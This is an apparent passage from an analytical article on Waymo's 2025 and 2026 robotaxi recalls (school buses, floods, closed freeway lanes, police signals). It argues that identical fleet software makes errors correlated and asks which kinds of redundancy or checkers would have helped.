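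American law makes such mistakes public. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA even if it has already repaired every vehicle, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains. Waymo owns all its cars and usually repairs them with a software update, so a recall seldom takes a car off the road. Waymo filed five recalls in the twelve months to November 2026.

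| Filed | Cars recalled | What the cars did | Known events |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Set off again while a stopped school bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out | 12 citations, no collisions |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | 1 car, with nobody in it |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove at speed into freeway construction zones | 13 entries |
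| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 11 entries, no collisions |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moved off although a police officer had signalled it to stop | 1 collision |

### Thousands of copies of one driver

Two robotaxis with the same software version that meet the same scene from nearly the same position will usually make the same mistake. Each car is a separate channel, and the correlation between their errors is then close to 1, as it is for two chips that run the same network. The cars are not backups for each other, though, so a fleet is not redundant in the way that two steering motors are.

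Suppose that human drivers misread 1 lane closure in 1,000, each independently of the others, and that 100 of them pass each closure. Over 1,000 closures they make about 100 mistakes, and only about five closures see two or more. Now replace the drivers with cars that all run the same program, which misreads one of the 1,000 closures. The cars have the same average error rate, but all 100 of their mistakes happen at one closure, in front of the same road crew. Real cars arrive at different times and in different lanes, so some of them would probably read the closure correctly.

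We can only infer whether learned models made the mistakes in Waymo's filings. Waymo left the cause of the defect blank on NHTSA's form in the school-bus, flood and construction filings. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the June recall identifies the component only as self-driving software (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo describes what the cars did and sometimes which function went wrong, but not whether the source was a network, a hand-written rule or a setting that an engineer chose. Learned models do most of Waymo's perception and prediction, so they are the likely source when a car misreads a row of cones. A hand-written rule is at least as plausible a source of the flooded-road mistake as a learned model.

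Waymo's second computer and its duplicate brakes and steering respond to hardware faults, and Waymo reported none in these filings.

An older recall shows how hard it is to tell from outside which part needs a backup. Between 2022 and 2024, at least seven Waymo cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers at low speed, according to NBC Washington. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers only software older than the release of 7 November 2024, and Waymo repaired all 1,212 cars with an update. The sensors had evidently recorded enough for better software to use, although a chain, like a distant pedestrian, gives them so little to record that the collisions seem to call for a better sensor.

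### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo says the defect affects faster roads, where its cars "may slow but not stop" for such water.

Another sensor would have added little, because the car had already detected the water, and cameras, lidar and radar mostly register a flood's surface and not its depth. The standby computer would have calculated the same plan. The error was in the response to the unknown depth, and the redundancy that could have helped is a checker with a rule such as "do not enter water unless it is known to be shallow". SafetyNet's rules prevented comparable planning mistakes in simulation.

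A checker can enforce that rule only if someone has thought to write it. If Waymo's engineers had considered slowing down an adequate response, a checker written to the same specification would have approved the plan. They may have preferred slowing down because stopping on a fast road in heavy rain risks a collision from behind. Waymo has not explained the choice.

The interim repair took effect on the same day in every car. Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads when they might flood. This is a kind of diversity, because a weather report does not depend on how the car interprets a wet road. But it also keeps cars off roads that stay dry, and it fails wherever water collects unexpectedly. The April restrictions were apparently not enough, because Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May after its cars entered flooded streets, according to CBS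 News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall.

### Construction zones and closed lanes

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes two groups of events that led to the June recall. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure and into lanes where crews were at work. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the seven Bay Area entries had each cause.

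Elliot Slade, a passenger, described one such drive in May to CBS News (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). He said the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, with police behind it, then left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

Different kinds of redundancy would have helped in the two places. Only a camera can read a closure sign, so lidar and radar are poor backups when a car misses one. But road authorities had planned the Phoenix closures in advance, and a list of planned closures does not depend on the car's sensors. Waymo's remedy included better identification of planned zones. A list cannot help when a crew closes a lane at short notice.

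In the Bay Area, the cars found a gap between cones, which suggests that they detected the cones but did not recognise what the row meant. A second sensor would only have confirmed that the cones were there. A second network might have interpreted them correctly, but only if its training had covered closures that the first network's had not. In cases where the planner recognised the zone but entered it to avoid something else, the problem was how it weighed one danger against another. A checker could reject that path, but the car would still need a safe alternative at freeway speed.

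Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, and every driverless car had it by 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times after misjudging closures made with cones, patrol cars or work vehicles, according to Báo Mới's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Three of these entries appear to be those in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, which reports that three cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November.

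A day later, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a *traffic break*. It briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that somebody can clear the road ahead. Hogan, who describes the practice in the InsideEVs article *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, was confused on first meeting one but stayed behind the police.

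Every sensor on the car could detect the patrol vehicles, so more sensors would not have helped either. A simple checker with a rule against overtaking on the shoulder might have helped, because it would have rejected the path without having to interpret what the police were doing. The rule would need an exception for pulling over, because the shoulder is also where a car with a fault should stop.

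That same day, 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, three more cars entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones. Every car had received the restriction at once, so they all had the same gap in it. Waymo tightened the limits over the next two days and then took its driverless cars off freeways.

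Waymo's cars are known to have entered closed lanes or construction zones on freeways 24 times from April to November, and 18 of those entries happened on four days. We would expect this clustering from identical drivers, but it is weak evidence of correlated errors. Crews tend to close freeways on the same nights and weekends, so unrelated drivers would also make some of their mistakes on the same days. Measuring the correlation would require the number of Waymo cars that passed the same closures correctly, which the June filing does not include.

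On 11 November, without waiting for a collision, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. CBS News reports that the DMV stressed that the November entries came after the corrective actions that followed similar incidents in May, and despite an earlier restriction. The ban stays until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

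*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order did not apply. The company still tests on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. They are a different kind of backup, because a person can usually tell what a row of cones means.

### One helpdesk for every car

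The June remedy also gave Waymo's remote staff more ability to help a car that has entered a construction zone. Like a specialist at the wheel, remote staff are unlikely to miss the same things the car misses, but all the cars depend on the same group of staff.

That dependence affected many cars at once in San Francisco in December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to more than 137,000 customers and darkened the traffic lights. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. The requests piled up, and cars waited in the road. City hearings later counted almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation. One stopped car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes,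 and people had to move about 60 cars by hand. No part had broken and, in most cases, no network had misread anything, since the lights really were out. More computers in each car would not have helped, but more staff or fewer requests would have shortened the queue. Waymo chose to update the fleet so that its cars have information about power cuts and proceed more decisively.

### The officer behind the traffic

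The second November recall concerns a collision on 8 May 2026. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled it to. Cross traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, the way ahead looked clear, and the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Báo Mới reports Waymo's diagnosis that the software did not fully maintain an officer's order while the officer was out of sight. Waymo knows of no other collision from this cause.

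Adding sensors to the roof would not have revealed the officer, because the passing vehicles blocked both cameras and lidar, and radar cannot recognize a gesture. Nor would it have revealed the other vehicle behind its obstruction. Cheng and colleagues propose confirming a traffic light by radio, which would get around the blockage, but the officer would need a transmitter.

The car had already received the information and needed only to keep it. A checker could do that with one rule, that an order to stop remains in force until somebody lifts it. The rule would also need another way to end the order, or the car could wait indefinitely after the officer had left. The checker would also have to recognise the order, and if it relied on the driving system's representation of the scene, it might lose the order at the same moment as the driving system.

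Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Until they received it, the other cars in the fleet presumably had the same weakness at every intersection where an officer was directing traffic.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. According to a letter from NHTSA to Waymo, the agency opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car that approached such a bus from a side street and passed in front of it.

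In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced its cars' behaviour to one software release, dated 20 August 2025. The cars already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. The software could then treat a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on. Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September. The first known event came on 22 September, and police or school authorities issued 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November.

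This filing points to a learned model more clearly than the others do, because Waymo has said that its learned world decoder predicts the behaviour of other road users. But Waymo did not say that the method it changed was a neural network.

The flaw also appeared only when an old feature was combined with a new prediction method, so testing each part separately would have missed it. A rule-based checker could have caught it by keeping the car stopped while the bus's lights were flashing. Engineers could also have caught it by running the new software and the previous version, which lacked the flaw, on the same recorded encounters with school buses. Their outputs would have differed when the new version drove on. This comparison finds only new mistakes, since an old one would appear in both versions.

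Waymo points out that the sensors and collision avoidance kept working as the cars passed the buses, and that nobody was hit. These systems are a second line of defence, but the law requires drivers to stop because a child can step out from behind the bus, where no sensor can detect them until very late. In one Austin case, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

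### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo defends itself mainly with its crash record. Potter reports that, by the company's latest figures, its cars driving with no human driver have had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury. In late 2025 the figures were 91% and 80%, according to BGR.

Waymo divides the number of crashes its cars have had by the miles they have driven, and compares the result with the rate for human drivers in the same areas. The human rate comes largely from police reports. Waymo raises it to allow for injuries not reported to the police, and weights it towards the kinds of street where its cars drive.

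Both adjustments are reasonable, but Waymo makes them itself, so outsiders may question their size. But an 82% reduction means that human drivers have about five and a half times as many injury crashes per mile, so the human rate would have to be more than five times too high to erase the advantage. For serious crashes, it would have to be 20 times too high. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, and at that rate Waymo's 200 million miles would produce only two or three.

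Independent evidence points the same way, though it compares Waymo with its own past rather than with human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because there were more cars. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, said in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) that self-driving cars should meet a higher standard than people do.

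The crash record and the recalls are compatible, because a crash rate leaves out errors that don't end in a crash, such as the 11 freeway entries in the autumn and the 12 school-bus citations. Hogan thinks Waymo's cars avoid obstacles well enough that passing the traffic break would probably have ended without harm, but that regulators would not accept even a small chance of a runaway robotaxi. An average per mile also does not show whether mistakes are scattered or concentrated on one road crew. It describes only the software that drove those miles, and the next release may introduce a new flaw, as the August 2025 release did.

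### One repair for every car

Because Waymo's cars run identical software, one update can correct a mistake in thousands of them, whereas a human driver who learns to wait behind a school bus teaches nobody else. If the update removes the mistake completely, it does so in every car that receives it. The school-bus update took 12 days to go from the first car to the last, and the construction update took 13. Flood restrictions reached the whole fleet in a day.

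The school-bus record is the best test of that argument, because Waymo identified the exact cause and updated every car by 17 November 2025. According to BGR, the Austin school district listed 19 violations that month, at least five of them after Waymo had reportedly fixed the problem. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the update. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 cars. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished the repair. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to find the causes of the later incidents, which may differ from the one Waymo corrected.

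NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the update shows that the repair did not end the problem, but the repair could have helped a great deal or hardly at all. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair, while the period after it lasted nearly a year. At an unchanged rate, about six in seven incidents would have come after the repair. If the update had cut the rate to a sixth, about half still would have, and the fleet's higher mileage in the later period would have raised that share.

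Correcting a bug is different from improving a model. Waymo's update stopped the software from putting clearing the way ahead of waiting. It could not guarantee the right behaviour for every bus, street and angle of approach, and any remaining weakness was again present in every car. Updates can also spread mistakes as efficiently as they repair them, and this flaw had itself arrived in an update.

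Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. A citation requires somebody to record the violation and report it, so the lack of citations is weaker evidence than a count of all encounters with school buses, which Waymo could supply from its own logs. If the problem did end in March, the repair took about six months from the first known event, and every car in the fleet had the remaining weakness until then.
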